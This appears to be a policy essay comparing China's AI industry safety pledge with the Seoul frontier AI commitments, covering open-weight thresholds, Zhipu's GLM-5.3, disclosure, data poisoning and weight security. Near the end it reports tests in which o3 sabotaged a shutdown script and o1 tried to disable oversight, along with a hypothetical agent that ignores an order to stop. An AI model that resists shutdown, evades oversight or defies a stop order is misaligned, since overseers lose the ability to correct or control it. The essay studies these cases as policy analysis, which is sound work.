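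If the company publishes Heron's weights, users who download the model will bypass the filters, identity checks and monitoring, which all run on the company's servers. The only safeguard left is Heron's training to refuse harmful requests. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), an attacker can undo safety training with a small number of harmful examples, and can get the model to write those examples itself. Well-meaning users can also weaken it by accident when they retrain a model on ordinary data. Most attackers would not need the skill to remove the safeguards themselves, because one professional team can do it and post the result for everyone else.

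Tse and colleagues argue that developers should judge an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced user could get it to do with further training. For Heron, that is 31, so a Seoul signatory with a limit of 20 could not release the weights. The Seoul text does not define "deploy", but publishing a model for anyone to run surely counts. The company could stay with the hosted service or try to build a safer model. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the most durable defences that Tse and colleagues know of, because users can't reactivate something the model never learned. But users can still supply the missing information themselves, and it would probably be hard to remove what makes a model good at hacking without also making it worse at programming.

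The alliance text requires only "appropriate" measures for the open release. A licence that forbids attacks, a warning on the download page or a separate, optional filter could each qualify, but none of them would change the 31. The company could publish the weights on the day it finished testing and plausibly argue it had kept its promise.

The only argument left to a Seoul signatory that badly wanted to publish would be that Heron adds just one network if a rival's open model can already breach 30. This argument is legitimate if the company originally defined its threshold by added risk, and Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a model with the tools already available. They also warn that small increases can add up. Five releases, each breaching two more networks than the last, would take attackers from 20 networks to 30, even though no single release made much difference.

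### Zhipu's two-week delay

In August 2026, Zhipu announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings during the delay.

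In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". But the company must have expected some improvement, because according to Axios it had trained the model on hacking exercises to make it better at finding flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, just ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, while Fable 5 scored 78.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5.

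Zhipu has since published the weights. The delay looks like Zhipu following the Seoul procedure, but the model card gives no risk threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether GLM-5.3 crossed one or whether further safeguards brought it back below. Zhipu could also argue that GLM-5.3 was not frontier AI as the Seoul commitments define it, since it matched the best models on one hacking test but not the other.

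Two weeks of work also could not stop people from removing the safeguards, and Zhipu acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Attackers may not have needed to remove the safeguards on the previous model, GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found in July 2026 that those safeguards allowed the model to help develop cyberattacks.

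GLM-5.3 also illustrates why Tse and colleagues want developers to test for the most capability a user could extract from a model. Zhipu built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which was already available with open weights. Later training alone raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4 to 54.4. Few attackers have Zhipu's resources, but a test of GLM-5.2 as released would have missed more than half of what a capable developer could get out of the same base model.

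The delay gave defenders a head start in repairing flaws, and open weights can also help them later. After a breach involving OpenAI's models, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on American models blocked its requests. Withholding weights therefore keeps them from some defenders too. The Seoul text allows companies to consider this when setting a threshold, but not to ignore the threshold once it is set.

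### A Chinese framework with red lines

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework with the kind of limits the alliance text lacks. For each danger, analysts consider where people will use a model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its capabilities would make the harm possible. From this they derive red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are specific threat scenarios that could lead to those outcomes and serve as early warnings. A model's position relative to the lines puts it in a green, yellow or red zone, and the zone determines what the developer may do.

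In November 2026, Concordia AI and Zhipu adapted the approach to open weights in the framework by Tse and colleagues. This table sets their rules beside the general ones, as described in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025):

| Zone | General rule (2025) | Rule for open weights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release, if the risk is acceptable even after users modify the model |
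| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged release, access for vetted researchers or approved uses, or a hosted service |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until safeguards are adequate | Suspend release and re-evaluate |

Heron's hosted version might count as yellow because its safeguards would keep the risk tolerable. Its weights could not count as green, because the modified versions are the most dangerous. The company would have to restrict access or, if Heron had crossed a red line, suspend the release. If developers discover only after release that an open model belongs in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can only recommend that others respond, such as the platforms that host copies.

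None of the 18 models that Shanghai AI Lab tested in July 2025 crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for hacking. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the lab couldn't rule out that most were also in it for biological and chemical risks. Zhipu's announcement 13 months later shows that the hacking result was soon out of date. By then, an update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), had added 17 harder scenarios to the hacking tests.

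Even with red lines, deciding whether to release a model takes judgment. Tse and colleagues want lower limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones, but they also want developers to consider how well society could withstand the harm, and to reach a "holistic judgment" instead of testing each factor separately. This is sensible, since a model that can find software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have fixed most of them. But it also makes it easier for a developer under commercial pressure to convince itself that a release is acceptable, and harder for outsiders to show that a model crossed a red line.

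The framework is also advice to developers in general, not a promise by Zhipu about its own models. A company that adopted it would go far beyond Commitment I.

### Why the alliance text has no red lines

Singer noted the missing red lines a month after the alliance published its text and suggested an economic explanation. The Chinese government wants AI to drive growth, and its crackdown on technology companies during the Covid years had raised worries about lasting damage. Red lines could have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. Singer offers this only as a possibility and does not cite anyone involved in the drafting.

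The drafters almost certainly knew about red lines when they left them out. CAICT had asked for examples of threshold policies in March 2024, and two months later, at the Seoul summit, the head of Concordia AI, Brian Tse, called for international agreement on red lines. In the same month as the alliance commitments, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which Shanghai AI Lab took as its guide, proposed red and yellow lines and cited Anthropic's policies as a model to build on. The drafters could also have introduced red lines in July 2025, when they added a promise to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios", but they kept the baselines.

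Other evidence supports Singer's premise about growth. Elmgren and colleagues, one of whom is Singer, conclude that frontier AI safety comes second to development in China's domestic and international policy. But Chinese institutions with official backing do call for limits. Elmgren and colleagues report that CnAISDA, in its founding document, advocates early-warning thresholds for AI that could pose catastrophic risks. So if concern for growth explains the alliance text, the reason can't be that officials reject thresholds in principle. They may accept them in research and diplomacy but hesitate to have 17 companies sign up to them.

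Webster suggests other possible reasons while addressing a related question, why Beijing has not stopped companies from releasing powerful open-weight models. One is that Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six months. If AI produces some unexpected danger, the Americans will probably meet it first, and Chinese officials will have time to react. This may explain why officials feel little urgency, but it is a weak reason for companies to refuse a threshold. A company gives up almost nothing by accepting a limit it does not expect to reach soon, and three Chinese companies did accept thresholds by signing the Seoul text.

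The government's own power to stop a release may be more important. Officials who can block any model they dislike have less need for a written promise, and may prefer to make the decision themselves. But it is then less clear why they would want promises about data protection or testing, which they could also require by order.

Companies, especially those that publish weights, had their own reasons to avoid a duty to stop. Open release has brought Chinese developers attention, investment and talent. It also lets other people run their models, which helps because, as Webster notes, a shortage of chips makes it hard for the developers to serve users and train new models at once. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, add that government support has contributed substantially to the success of these models, though the companies' ways of making money from them remain unproven. A threshold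 would restrict companies that publish weights the most, because they can't rely on hosted safeguards to get back under it. The alliance text's undemanding clause on open-source releases fits this explanation well.

There may also be a practical reason the commitments set no threshold for catastrophic misuse. The text covers AI in general, and the signatories include an image-recognition company and two telecoms groups, so such a threshold would have meant little to some of them. Others may have been unable to measure whether they had reached one, since Elmgren and colleagues describe China's risk evaluations as far less mature than American and British ones. This explains the December 2024 drafting better than the decision seven months later to leave the baselines unchanged, because Shanghai AI Lab had just shown that Chinese researchers could run such tests.

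Singer's explanation is probably right, but the interests of companies that publish open weights explain more of the wording. The two reinforce each other, and both could change. In July 2026 Xi Jinping encouraged open source while also calling for better measures against "loss of control". DigiChina's *Forum* identifies this as his first known use of the term specifically about AI. Webster expects officials to restrict open releases only when security risks that they can't mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. That is a kind of threshold, but the government has not published it, and companies can't test their models against it.

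## What must be disclosed, and to whom

Companies set their own risk limits under both texts, so the public can judge those limits only if companies publish them. The Seoul text mainly requires signatories to publish how they deal with severe risks. Commitment V, the alliance text's disclosure clause, mainly covers the individual model, and much of the information it calls for is the kind found in a product manual.

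The Seoul disclosure duties appear in several parts of the UK government's text. The opening paragraph requires companies to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit of February 2025, and this is the only duty with a deadline. The list of best practices adds a public report on what models can do. Paragraphs VII and VIII require companies to be open about how they are carrying out the other commitments and what part outsiders play.

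In the China AI Industry Alliance's English version of Commitment V, companies promise to "proactively disclose safety and security governance measures", give clear information about their models and tell the public about potential risks. "Proactively" presumably means without waiting for a request. But neither text requires a company to describe a model before releasing it, so a company could explain a model's limitations months after release.

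### Capabilities, uses and risks

The two texts are most alike in requiring signatories to disclose capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Only the Seoul list includes domains of "inappropriate use". If a chatbot gives good general health advice but often gets children's doses wrong, a Seoul signatory should warn people not to use it for prescribing. An alliance signatory must disclose that the model makes mistakes with doses, but doesn't have to add the warning.

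Under the alliance text, companies must inform the public of the potential risks of their models, whether or not those models are at the frontier. The Seoul text has no equivalent requirement for individual models. A signatory's safety framework should give examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk, but these can be hypothetical, so readers may learn little from them about the model on sale.

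### Governance and test results

Commitment V does not define "governance measures". A page naming the company's safety leader and describing the team's powers would count, but a paragraph saying that the company has a safety committee arguably would too.

A Seoul safety framework has to contain more than that, including thresholds and the reasons for them. Paragraph VII also requires "public transparency on the implementation" of Paragraphs I to VI. A framework describes what a company plans to do, so the company should also report what it did. For Heron, the invented chatbot, the framework would give the limit on breached networks. The report would add how many networks Heron breached with and without safeguards, and why the company offered it only as a hosted service.

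Paragraph VII does not mention test results, however. A company could claim compliance by writing only that it had tested Heron and found the remaining risk acceptable, which would give outsiders nothing to check. The alliance text is weaker still, because under Commitment VI companies share research findings with the public, and routine product tests may not count as research.

### Incidents and outsiders

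Neither text obliges a company to tell the public when something goes wrong. Seoul signatories promise "to work toward information sharing", without saying what they will share or with whom. They also promise to reward outsiders who find and report flaws, but this doesn't oblige them to disclose what they learn. Alliance signatories undertake to "identify and report security vulnerabilities" in their infrastructure, without saying to whom.

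The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a non-profit has experts grade nine AI companies, describes several stricter rules elsewhere. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and a Californian law gives developers 15 days to report most incidents classed as critical. By contrast, OpenAI, which signed the Seoul commitments, has no written requirement to notify any outside body.

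Chinese companies have a legal duty to report some incidents. Rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, adjust their models if necessary and inform the authorities. The Future of Life Institute notes that this duty is not directly tied to catastrophic events. The reports go to officials, not to the public.

Paragraph VIII of the Seoul text requires companies to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public help to assess the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks and whether they are following those frameworks. Because of the words "if at all", a company that consults nobody can comply by saying so. That disclosure would still be useful, though few companies would want to make it. The alliance text's preamble accepts the oversight of "all stakeholders", but none of its commitments requires a company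 to describe what those stakeholders do.

### What a company may keep to itself

Paragraph VII has two exceptions, and the company itself judges whether they apply. It need not publish information if doing so would "increase risk", or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The wording leaves unclear whether the proportionality test applies to both exceptions or only to the second. If it applies only to the second, a company could withhold any information whose publication would increase risk even slightly, however useful it would be to the public.

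Some secrecy is plainly justified. Heron's maker, for example, should not publish the prompts that defeat its filters. Withholding the number of networks breached would be harder to defend, because publishing it would warn the public without teaching anyone how to break in. But the text does not require a company to say when it has left something out, so a reader who finds no result for biological weapons can't tell whether the company withheld it or never ran the test.

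The exceptions are in Paragraph VII, but the duty to publish a safety framework is in the opening paragraph. On a plain reading, a company may leave sensitive details out of its framework but may not cite secrecy as a reason for having no framework.

When companies withhold details from the public, they should still share them with their home governments, or a body those governments appoint, "as appropriate". Chinese officials may therefore see what Zhipu withholds, but no clause requires Zhipu to reveal whether it has shared anything.

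Commitment V has no exceptions, but it is vague enough that a company can comply without revealing much. The company can also disclose risks through "model documentation, service agreements, or others", which covers almost any channel. Few customers closely read the service agreement they accept before using a product, and its main purpose is usually to protect the company. A company could arguably keep the promise by including a line saying that answers may be inaccurate and that users rely on them at their own risk.

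A service agreement also reaches only the people who sign it. This matters a great deal for open weights, because anybody with the hardware can run the model and offer it to others, whose contract is then with the host. Amazon's cloud service, for example, added Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in the autumn of 2026. When Zhipu released the weights in August, Zhipu executive Li Zixuan said the licence requires a security review from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to sell access to the model, according to a Chinese news report. Smaller hosts can skip the review, and nothing in Commitment V obliges them to pass on Zhipu's warnings.

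### No duty to publish a model's rules

Some developers publish a specification of how a model should behave, including which principles it should follow, whose instructions take priority and what it should refuse to do. The European code of practice calls for this specification and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. The Seoul and alliance texts call for neither, though a Seoul framework might mention changes to a model's behaviour as one way to reduce risk.

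A specification helps outsiders tell a fault from a deliberate choice. When Colville of the China Media Project examined a Zhipu model's answer about Taiwan, for example, he had no published rule to compare it with. With one, a reader could check whether Zhipu wanted the model to answer that way, and Zhipu would have to defend the rule or correct the model.

This omission also occurs outside China. The Future of Life Institute found no detailed specification for Zhipu's GLM-5 or for the models of DeepSeek and Alibaba. It also found none for the models of Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral, all three of which are covered by the Seoul commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone beyond what they signed in Seoul by publishing specifications, and OpenAI's is about 28,000 words long. Meta has promised to publish one too.

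### A checklist, applied to GLM-5.3

Zhipu opened its newest model, GLM-5.4, to subscribers of its coding service on 23 November 2026 and said that other software developers would get access once the company had completed a safety evaluation (Yicai, *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放*, 2026). That access began nine days later (IT之家, *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致*, 2026). In November Zhipu was still only planning to release GLM-5.4's weights, so GLM-5.3, whose weights have been public since August, is a better test of what the company publishes with an open model.

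The table lists what signatories to each text should make available to readers. The last column covers the model card that accompanies the weights (*GLM-5.3*) and the *GLM-5.3* guide for developers.

| What to look for | Seoul commitments | Alliance commitments | GLM-5.3 model card and guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Yes | Yes | Detailed scores for coding, office work and hacking |
| Limitations | Yes | Yes | Some: text input only, behind the best American models on several tests |
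| Suitable uses | Yes | Yes | Complex programming and long tasks |
| Unsuitable uses | Yes | Not by name | None |
| Risks | In the safety framework | Yes, through any channel | No section on risks |
| How the company governs safety | Yes, in the safety framework | Yes | None |
| Safety test results | Implied by Paragraph VII, with exceptions | No | None |
| Incidents involving the model | No | No | None |
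| Outsiders' role in assessing risk | Yes, even if they have none | No | Not explained |
| Specification of behaviour | No | No | None |

Zhipu discloses a lot about capabilities. The model card compares GLM-5.3 with its predecessor and six rival models, and long footnotes give the time limits and settings for many of the tests. On ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, while GLM-5.2 completed 39. Zhipu also acknowledges that it trails its American rivals, writing that "capability is growing fastest exactly where we are furthest behind." Zhipu published less about GLM-5.2. The US government's CAISI noted that the company had reported no results on hacking benchmarks for that model.

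But the guide lists the hacking results under "Key Advancements", next to the gains in coding. Readers can infer that a model so good at attacking software might be dangerous if misused. Neither document states this risk, warns against particular uses, or reports how well the model's safeguards resist attempts to bypass them.

The footnotes come closest to describing how the model behaves. For one coding test, Zhipu used automatic checks to prevent "malicious behaviors" such as unauthorised downloads. For several others, it restricted internet access to stop the model from cheating. Zhipu does not report how often GLM-5.3 attempted any of these behaviors.

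The most surprising omission from the model card is the results of the safety evaluation for which Zhipu delayed releasing the weights by two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Zhipu carried out the evaluation with vetted security partners. The evaluation presumably helped Zhipu decide that it could release the model. Publishing some details might have helped attackers, but a summary of what the partners tested and whether the safeguards held probably would not have.

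The guide does describe other work with outsiders. Security teams in China used Zhipu's models to search real software for flaws and found 2,436 in 269 projects. The oldest flaw was about 40 years old. Zhipu's public ledger records each flaw when it is disclosed, along with its severity and how long it had been in the code. Yicai's August report on GLM-5.3 adds that Tsinghua University and Tencent's Xuanwu security lab took part, and that the flaws were being reported to China's national vulnerability databases. Yicai calls this red-teaming, but the teams used the model to attack other people's software, whereas the Seoul text asks for outsiders to attack the model itself and for the company to explain their role in assessing its risks.

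None of this proves that Zhipu broke its alliance promise. A company would normally describe a safety team or committee on its website, not in a model card, and Commitment V lets Zhipu put its warnings in a service agreement. The Seoul text is stricter. It requires a public statement of inappropriate uses and a safety framework, which Zhipu had not published by the summer of 2026.

When GLM-5.3's weights came out, Zhipu was advertising a score that it said put the model among the world's frontier models, level with Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That publicity weakens any argument Zhipu could still make that GLM-5.3 is not frontier AI and that the Seoul duties don't apply to it.

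## Protecting data and infrastructure, and controlling what systems output

Commitment V allows companies to disclose very little, but the two before it, on data and infrastructure, are the most detailed in the alliance text. They mostly cover ordinary computer security, along with a few problems specific to AI. The Seoul text has much less on security and focuses on one asset, the weights of unreleased models.

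Singer says the alliance text has "more comprehensive" security requirements for data and "critical infrastructures". The requirements are indeed more detailed, but "critical infrastructures" could mislead readers because the term usually refers to things like power grids and hospitals. Commitment IV covers the software and hardware on which companies run their AI systems.

### Poisoned data and leaked files

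In the China AI Industry Alliance's English version of Commitment III, companies first promise policies and technical measures to "detect and promptly address data poisoning incidents". Data poisoning means planting false or malicious material in a model's training data to change what the model later does.

Suppose an attacker knows that the makers of Heron, the invented chatbot, collect programming examples from public websites. The attacker posts several hundred samples in which any program that mentions a certain bank leaves out the password check, and Heron learns the pattern. A programmer at the bank then gets a program that lets anybody in. Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem because Heron writes sound code for everyone else.

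If the company finds the samples before training, it can delete them. Fixing the problem after training is much harder. CAICT explains in its January 2026 report that a large model has so many parameters that developers struggle to work out how any of them affects an answer, so they can't easily trace a fault to its source. They may have to retrain the model. Commitment III does not specify what "address" involves, so a company might argue that filtering the model's answers is enough.

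Companies also promise to ensure the "accuracy and reliability of training data". Nobody could do this literally, because language models learn from huge amounts of web text, including novels, jokes and lies. The Chinese verb in the July 2025 revision published by CnAISDA is 把控, which is closer to "keep control of" than to "ensure". According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the revision left the first five commitments unchanged, so its Chinese wording is a fair guide to what the companies signed in December 2024. Keeping control would include vetting sources, removing errors and supervising the people who label data, all of which CAICT recommends. It would also cover contamination that no attacker intended. CAICT cites a Tsinghua University study that found pollution in as much as 46.6 per cent of the Chinese vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models (the words and fragments from which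 they build Chinese text).

The rest of Commitment III concerns data that a company handles while running its service. The company must encrypt this data and control access to it to protect business secrets, users' privacy and the files users upload. Encryption makes a stolen disk unreadable, and access controls determine which people and programs may open a file. Neither helps if the model is allowed to read a file and repeats its contents to the wrong person. This can easily happen when an organisation connects a chatbot to a knowledge base, a collection of internal documents that the software searches before answering. If the search ignores who is asking, a nurse who asks Heron about the hospital's budget could be told a colleague's salary.

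The last sentence of the commitment deals with this danger. In the Chinese text, companies must ensure that models do not "illegally output" (非法输出) business secrets, private information or uploaded knowledge bases, so a model that insults a customer or explains how to build a bomb doesn't breach the clause. The English version, "Prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models", omits the list of protected information. It therefore looks like a general rule about behaviour, which would be the only one in the two texts. The translation of 非法 is defensible, since Chinese computing texts often use the word for "unauthorised".

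The narrower rule has the advantage that a company can test it. Heron's makers could put 100 fictitious patient records in the hospital's knowledge base and have testers without permission try to extract them. Each record that appeared in an answer would count as a failure. CAICT has built a question-answering system that should pass this kind of test, because it checks each user's permissions before answering from stored documents.

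Commitment III doesn't specify who must give authorisation. Customers would probably assume that they do, but a service agreement could authorise the company to train its next model on their files. The clause therefore protects users better from intruders and other users than from the company.

### Servers and emergencies

Under Commitment IV, companies promise to monitor and protect the systems on which their AI runs. They also promise regular penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break into the servers, accounts and programs around a model. This differs from red-teaming, which attacks the model itself, mainly through what testers ask it. Companies must also have emergency procedures, make clear who is accountable in an emergency and plan improvements afterwards. The Seoul text has no clause on emergencies.

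CAICT describes a flaw that such a test should catch. Ollama, a free program that lets people run DeepSeek's models on their own machines, opened a network port by default without checking the identity of anyone who connected. Attackers could use the port to steal sensitive information, feed the system falsehoods or disable it. CAICT also describes how iFlytek, one of the signatories, tests its training platform and administration pages for similar flaws, such as functions that work without authorisation.

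But the Ollama example also shows a limit of Commitment IV. Ollama is not DeepSeek's product, and the machines belong to its users. Even if DeepSeek secured its own servers perfectly, people running its open weights could remain exposed. At most, Commitment I's clause on "appropriate" measures for open-source releases might require DeepSeek to warn them.

The emergency plan is also for infrastructure incidents. If Heron deleted a customer's files by mistake while every server worked normally, the company could argue that its plan did not apply. In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published broader guidelines, which set out how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

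### Stolen weights

In the Seoul text published by the UK government, companies promise to invest in protecting their private and unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders. An insider might be an employee who copies the weights for money, out of resentment or under pressure from a foreign government. A penetration test may miss this danger because the insider already has a valid password. Companies can reduce the risk by giving fewer people access to the weights, requiring two people to approve any copy and watching for unusually large transfers.

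Theft of model weights matters so much in the Seoul commitments because a thief can run the model without the safeguards on the company's servers. One theft could undo most of the work that kept a risk below its threshold. The UK government's press release on the commitments gives misuse by "bad actors" as its example of a risk companies should measure, and stolen weights would be very useful to them.

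The promise to "invest" in security is weak, because a company that spends heavily and still loses its weights has arguably kept it. Paragraph III is more demanding. It includes "robust security controls" for unreleased weights among the measures for keeping risk within limits, but the company decides what counts as robust.

Zhipu publishes the weights of its main models, so its duty to protect them often lasts only a short time. If someone had stolen GLM-5.3 during the two weeks when Zhipu held it back, the model would have been in circulation before Zhipu had finished strengthening its safeguards. After the release, anyone could download the weights. Zhipu would still have to protect versions it never meant to publish, such as one from before the safety training, though these are worth less to a thief when removing the safeguards from a public model is cheap.

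The alliance text does not mention model weights. Commitment IV covers systems in deployment, so it may not cover the computers that store a finished but unreleased model. Commitment III could be read generously to protect weights as a business secret. Theft may have seemed less pressing because the pledge was for companies that often release their weights publicly.

The Seoul signatories also promise to "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". The usual method is a bug bounty, a payment to outsiders who report a flaw. "Issues" is broad enough to include bad behaviour by a model as well as security flaws in software. Under Commitment IV, a company looks for its own flaws but has no obligation to reward outsiders who find them. CAICT is partly making up for this by building a database of AI vulnerabilities, with rules for reports from security firms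 and independent hackers. CAICT acknowledges in its report that Chinese companies still lack a common procedure for handling flaws and a place to share information about them.

| | Alliance commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| What companies protect | Training data; secrets, personal data and uploaded files; systems in use | Weights of unreleased models |
| From whom or what | Data poisoners, intruders, users without permission, leaks by the model | Outside thieves and insiders |
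| Who benefits most | The company and its customers | People whom a stolen model could harm |
| Who looks for flaws | The company | The company, and outsiders with an incentive |

The alliance's choice suits companies that sell AI to hospitals, banks and factories, which want to know what will happen to their data. It also suits companies whose models pose no catastrophic risk. But if a Chinese company trained a model too dangerous to release, the alliance text would not clearly require the company to protect it from theft.

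### The few clauses on behaviour

Nearly all of these duties fall on the company. It must encrypt, monitor, test, report and appoint people. Only a handful of clauses in the two texts have any bearing on how an AI system itself should behave:

| Clause | Where | What it requires of the system | Testable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "unauthorized outputs" | Alliance III | Keep secrets, private data and uploaded files from people without permission | Yes |
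| Marking of AI-generated content | Seoul best practices | Let users recognise AI-generated audio and visual content | Yes |
| "Reliability" | Alliance II | Become more reliable, by no stated amount | Only against the company's own measure |
| "Modifying system behaviours" | Seoul III | Behave in whatever way keeps risk below the threshold | Only once the company sets a threshold |
| Bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" | Alliance VI, December 2024 | Nothing directly; the company studies the risks | No |
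| "People-centered" | Alliance preamble | A general aim | No |
| "AI for good", or helping with the world's greatest challenges | Alliance preamble and VI; Seoul best practices | A general aim | No |

The Seoul clause on marking calls for "mechanisms that enable users to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated". It doesn't cover text or specify a method, so a company could use a visible label or an invisible watermark, though a watermark only helps users who have a tool to detect it. A proper test would also check whether the mark survives ordinary reposting. CAICT reports that platforms easily lose or damage a file's metadata when they compress or re-edit it, and that many AI-generated clips on Chinese short-video platforms still carry no label.

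The alliance text has no clause on marking AI output, but this matters less because Chinese requirements also call for labels. CAICT lists both visible and hidden labels among the things a generative AI service needs to comply.

The Seoul text gives "modifying system behaviours" as one example of how to reduce a risk. A company worried about hacking could train Heron to refuse requests for attack code. It could instead leave Heron's behaviour unchanged and sell access only to vetted customers, if that kept the risk below the threshold.

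It is much harder to tell what the general aims require. In the English preamble to the alliance text, signatories "will ensure" that the application of AI "always remains people-centered". The July 2025 version has the same English sentence, but the verb in its Chinese text is 促进, which means "promote". "People-centered" is also a stock phrase in Chinese policy. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), published three months before the alliance text, also takes a people-centered approach. A company could apply the phrase to almost any product. CAICT warns that chatbots can make users emotionally dependent by keeping them talking, but the maker of such a chatbot could call it people-centered because people enjoy using it.

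Companies that followed up on the Seoul commitments have continued to emphasize procedure. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, compared their published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The paper describes the policies as protocols for evaluating severe risks and reducing them through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices.

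### Whom should a system obey?

Neither text specifies when a system should refuse a request, whose instructions it should follow when two people disagree, or whether it must let people correct it or switch it off. These gaps matter more for an agent, which carries out tasks by itself, than for a chatbot that only answers questions.

In a hypothetical case, a shipping company uses Heron as an agent. An employee tells Heron to clear out old files, and it starts deleting current ones. An administrator orders it to stop, but it continues in order to finish the task. Its maker had assessed the risks, red-teamed the model, encrypted the customer's data and warned in the documentation that the agent might take unintended actions. The maker has therefore kept its promises under the alliance text. It has broken a Seoul commitment only if it ignored a threshold that covers such behaviour, and the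 loss of one customer's files would hardly count as a severe risk.

Tests have already produced milder versions of this. CAICT's report describes an experiment by the American group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model was explicitly instructed to allow itself to be shut down, but bypassed or sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 tests. CAICT also recommends training models to recognise the limits of safe behaviour, but the pledge it drafted does not require this.

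One good reason to leave behaviour out of a voluntary pledge is that governments can set the rules themselves, and China's has done so quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists rules from January 2023 that require deepfake services to remove illegal or harmful content, keep records and report the incident to the authorities. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) covers newer measures, including the ban in its title and final rules on ethics review from the industry ministry and nine other institutions. It adds that TC260 made agent safety one of six priorities for its AI safety standards work in 2026. Regulators can amend such rules as products change, whereas a pledge written for the chatbots of 2024 might have become outdated.

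The other reason is disagreement about values. The Seoul signatories came from several countries whose governments would disagree widely about when a model should refuse. The companies could all agree to assess risks and set thresholds because each could apply that procedure to its own idea of good behaviour. A shared rule on obedience would also have raised the awkward question of whether a government's orders should override a user's. Chinese regulators already restrict what models can say about politics, so people outside China may be glad that the alliance did not try to write a common set of values.

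This defence works fairly well for values but less well for control. Chinese law has mostly dealt with what systems output. After the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that the authorities were still focused primarily on information security and political content, rather than on systems that might escape human control. That may be changing. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in the second version of TC260's framework, and according to a September 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, China's AI regulator has flagged the same risk. But a warning does not oblige a company to make its agent stop when told to. *AI Safety in China* also reports that CAICT itself gives loss of control a medium-to-low priority because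 it thinks such events are unlikely in the near term.

The signatories would have had little trouble agreeing on the value of human control. The alliance's 2019 draft pledge had included it. At the Shanghai conference where CAICT released the July 2025 revision, Premier Li Qiang argued that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI. By then there was also evidence that AI systems could undermine human control. In January 2025, Singer had mentioned a test in which OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its oversight mechanism in 5 per cent of cases.

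Palisade's experiment also shows that a promise about shutdown can be specific. Companies could have agreed to measure how often a model ignores an order to stop, and to fix the model before release if it did so too often. They would still have had to decide who may give the order and prevent an attacker from posing as that person. The access controls in Commitment III raise the same problems.

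## Frontier risks and the harms left out

Only one phrase in the December 2024 alliance text mentions the problem of control. Under Commitment VI, companies promised to look for "uncontrollable elements" in some of their newest products. In July 2025 the drafters replaced that sentence with one about misuse. They also added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and presented the revised text as stronger on frontier risks.

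### Commitment VI, before and after

The table compares the China AI Industry Alliance's English text of December 2024 with the bilingual version that CnAISDA launched in July 2025.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Advance frontier safety research | The same, and "prevent safety and security risks in frontier fields" |
| Technologies named | Agents based on large models; embodied intelligence | None |
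| Risks named | "Potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" | "Abuse" of AI in frontier fields and high-risk scenarios |
| Duty | Assess the risks | Assess the risks and prevent them |
| Publishing research | Directly after the sentence on risks | In the sentence on AI for good |

Embodied intelligence is AI in a physical body, such as a robot or a self-driving car. An "uncontrollable element" could be a robot arm that lurches when its camera fogs up, or an agent that ignores an order to stop. The July text drops the phrase without replacing it. The Chinese version doesn't mention agents, robots, bias or control either, so the change is not a translation error.

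The new sentence is about harm that people do with AI. The Chinese word translated as "abuse" is 滥用, the usual term for misuse. In ordinary Chinese it covers criminals as well as careless users, and it would be strange to worry about "high-risk scenarios" without considering criminals. A company's lawyer might still argue that the pledge leaves out malicious use, because the standards committee TC260 lists 滥用 alongside 误用 (mistaken use) and 恶用 (malicious use) in its risk framework.

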